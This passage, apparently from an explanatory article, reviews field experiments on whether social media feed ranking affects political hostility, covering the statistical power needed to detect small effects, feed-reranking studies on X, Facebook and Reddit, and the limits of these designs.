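With 9,000 participants, the smallest average effect that researchers can reliably detect is about 0.06 standard deviations. Slanted recommendations could have a smaller average effect and still change many people's attitudes. If they moved 2 percent of YouTube's more than 2 billion monthly users by a full standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, they would change the attitudes of over 40 million people, but the average effect would be only 0.02. Researchers would need about 78,000 participants to detect that reliably. They would need fewer if they also asked the same questions before the experiment,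 because they could then subtract much of the variation between people. With a correlation of 0.8 between the answers before and after, about 28,000 participants would be enough, which is still three times as many as Liu and colleagues had.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In all these experiments, researchers changed who or what people saw without specifically targeting hostility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) targeted it directly.

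The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted a user's X feed and sent it to a language model, which let them run the experiment without X's cooperation. The model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. A post with at least four counted as hostile. The extension then reordered the feed within about three seconds.

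In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. For the first three days, the extension left everyone's feed unchanged. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others, and each group had its own control group. The added posts matched the user's own politics.

| Treatment | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 | 95 percent confidence interval |
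|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91 percent | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Hostile posts added | +23 percent | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The results are each only just statistically significant, but they come from two separate experiments and are in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their feeds, so few probably guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

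A 23 percent increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91 percent reduction. Adding hostile posts may have more effect than removing the same amount, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell. The added posts also differed from the removed ones because they attacked only the other side.

People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended. Piccardi and colleagues didn't test how long the change in warmth towards the other party lasted.

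It is unclear whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces their use of X. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent on the platform or in likes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes.

The experiment shows that more hostile posts can worsen feelings, but not that X's own ranking makes people dislike each other. Other research shows that engagement ranking can increase the supply of such posts. In a Bluesky experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), it increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the 2024 election. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's whole algorithm on real users and found no increase in affective polarisation, although the other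 results together suggest that engagement ranking should increase it.

One possible reason is that X's algorithm also showed people more entertainment, which could offset some of the hostility. Another is that Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer before a presidential election and excluded anyone with very little politics in their feed. Politics and social issues made up 32 percent of the posts participants saw.

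### Ranking that favours common ground

If hostile posts make people colder towards the other side, showing people posts that both sides value might make them warmer. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested this "bridging" approach and related ideas in the longest experiment so far. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025.

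Participants kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternatives:

- one that moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- one that did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage
- one that replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable
- one that replaced them with posts that challenge stereotypes of the two parties
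- one that added news from credible outlets with a range of political leanings

On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Part of this reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which lowers affective polarisation as researchers usually measure it but isn't what most people would hope for.

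Only two of the alternatives had a statistically significant effect on their own. Adding news reduced the index by 0.044 standard deviations, and promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones reduced it by 0.042. Promoting constructive posts alone did not have a significant effect, which fits Piccardi's evidence that hostile posts matter. But the difference between the two constructive-post versions was not significant, so the experiment can't show that demoting hostile posts caused the reduction.

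The overall result isn't very secure. It was one of ten main outcomes, three of which changed significantly, and its p-value was only just below 0.05. The estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, but each was compared with the same control group, so they aren't independent confirmations. Many people also dropped out. The analysis includes just over half of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, and the researchers received only 3,739 responses to the final survey. They found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

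A feed that makes people slightly less hostile can also make them slightly less satisfied. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those whose feeds had added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. They also spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

### What these designs can miss

The effects on feelings are small, but Stray and colleagues argue they would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also couldn't change what other people posted.

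The second limit applies to every experiment that assigns people individually. Suppose a platform's algorithm raises the number of hostile posts in every 100 from 10 to 16. If only one user switches it off, that user might still see 13, because friends repost things the algorithm showed them. The experiment would compare 16 with 13 and detect only half the difference between a platform with the algorithm and one without it. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole networks of friends to the same feed, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no experiment that has done so.

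Simulations can give a rough idea of what experiments miss. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* fits a model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 and simulates switching everyone to a chronological feed. In every month studied, the switch made the audiences of different groups of news outlets and politicians overlap more. But the model takes their posts as given and simulates only retweets, so it can't show whether anyone's opinions would change or how politicians would adapt to a feed that rewarded different things.

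Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to testing a platform by taking it away. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped using it for a week, they would still be able to speak the language, but this would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, someone whose opinions formed over ten years on Facebook may not change them after three months with a different feed.

A null result after an algorithm is turned off can't rule out an effect from past exposure. The X experiment is the best evidence that this problem is real, since the algorithm had an effect when researchers turned it on but not when they turned it off. Nyhan and colleagues found some evidence against it on Facebook, where people who had joined recently reacted no differently from people who had been members for years. If past exposure had made people harder to change, the newer members should have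 reacted more. We can't tell from these results how large any past effect was.

Results also depend on which outcome is measured. On X, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed changed views on current events but not feelings about the parties, while a week of more or fewer hostile posts did change those feelings. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert concluded from such results that changing the political balance of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. This fits the Meta studies, where political balance changed a lot and incivility only slightly, but it fits the bridging study less well, because adding news worked about as well as demoting hostility.

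None of these experiments separates the effects of exploration and engagement ranking. When X users switch to a chronological feed, they lose both, along with most posts by strangers. Piccardi and Stray reordered or replaced posts after the platform had selected them, so any exploration by the platform continued for everyone. Google's tests on short videos varied how much the system explored, but the researchers measured viewing and satisfaction, not political attitudes. To find out whether exploration itself polarises users, a platform would have to keep its scoring formula the same, vary only the share of posts it shows to learn their preferences, and survey them about their political views before and after.
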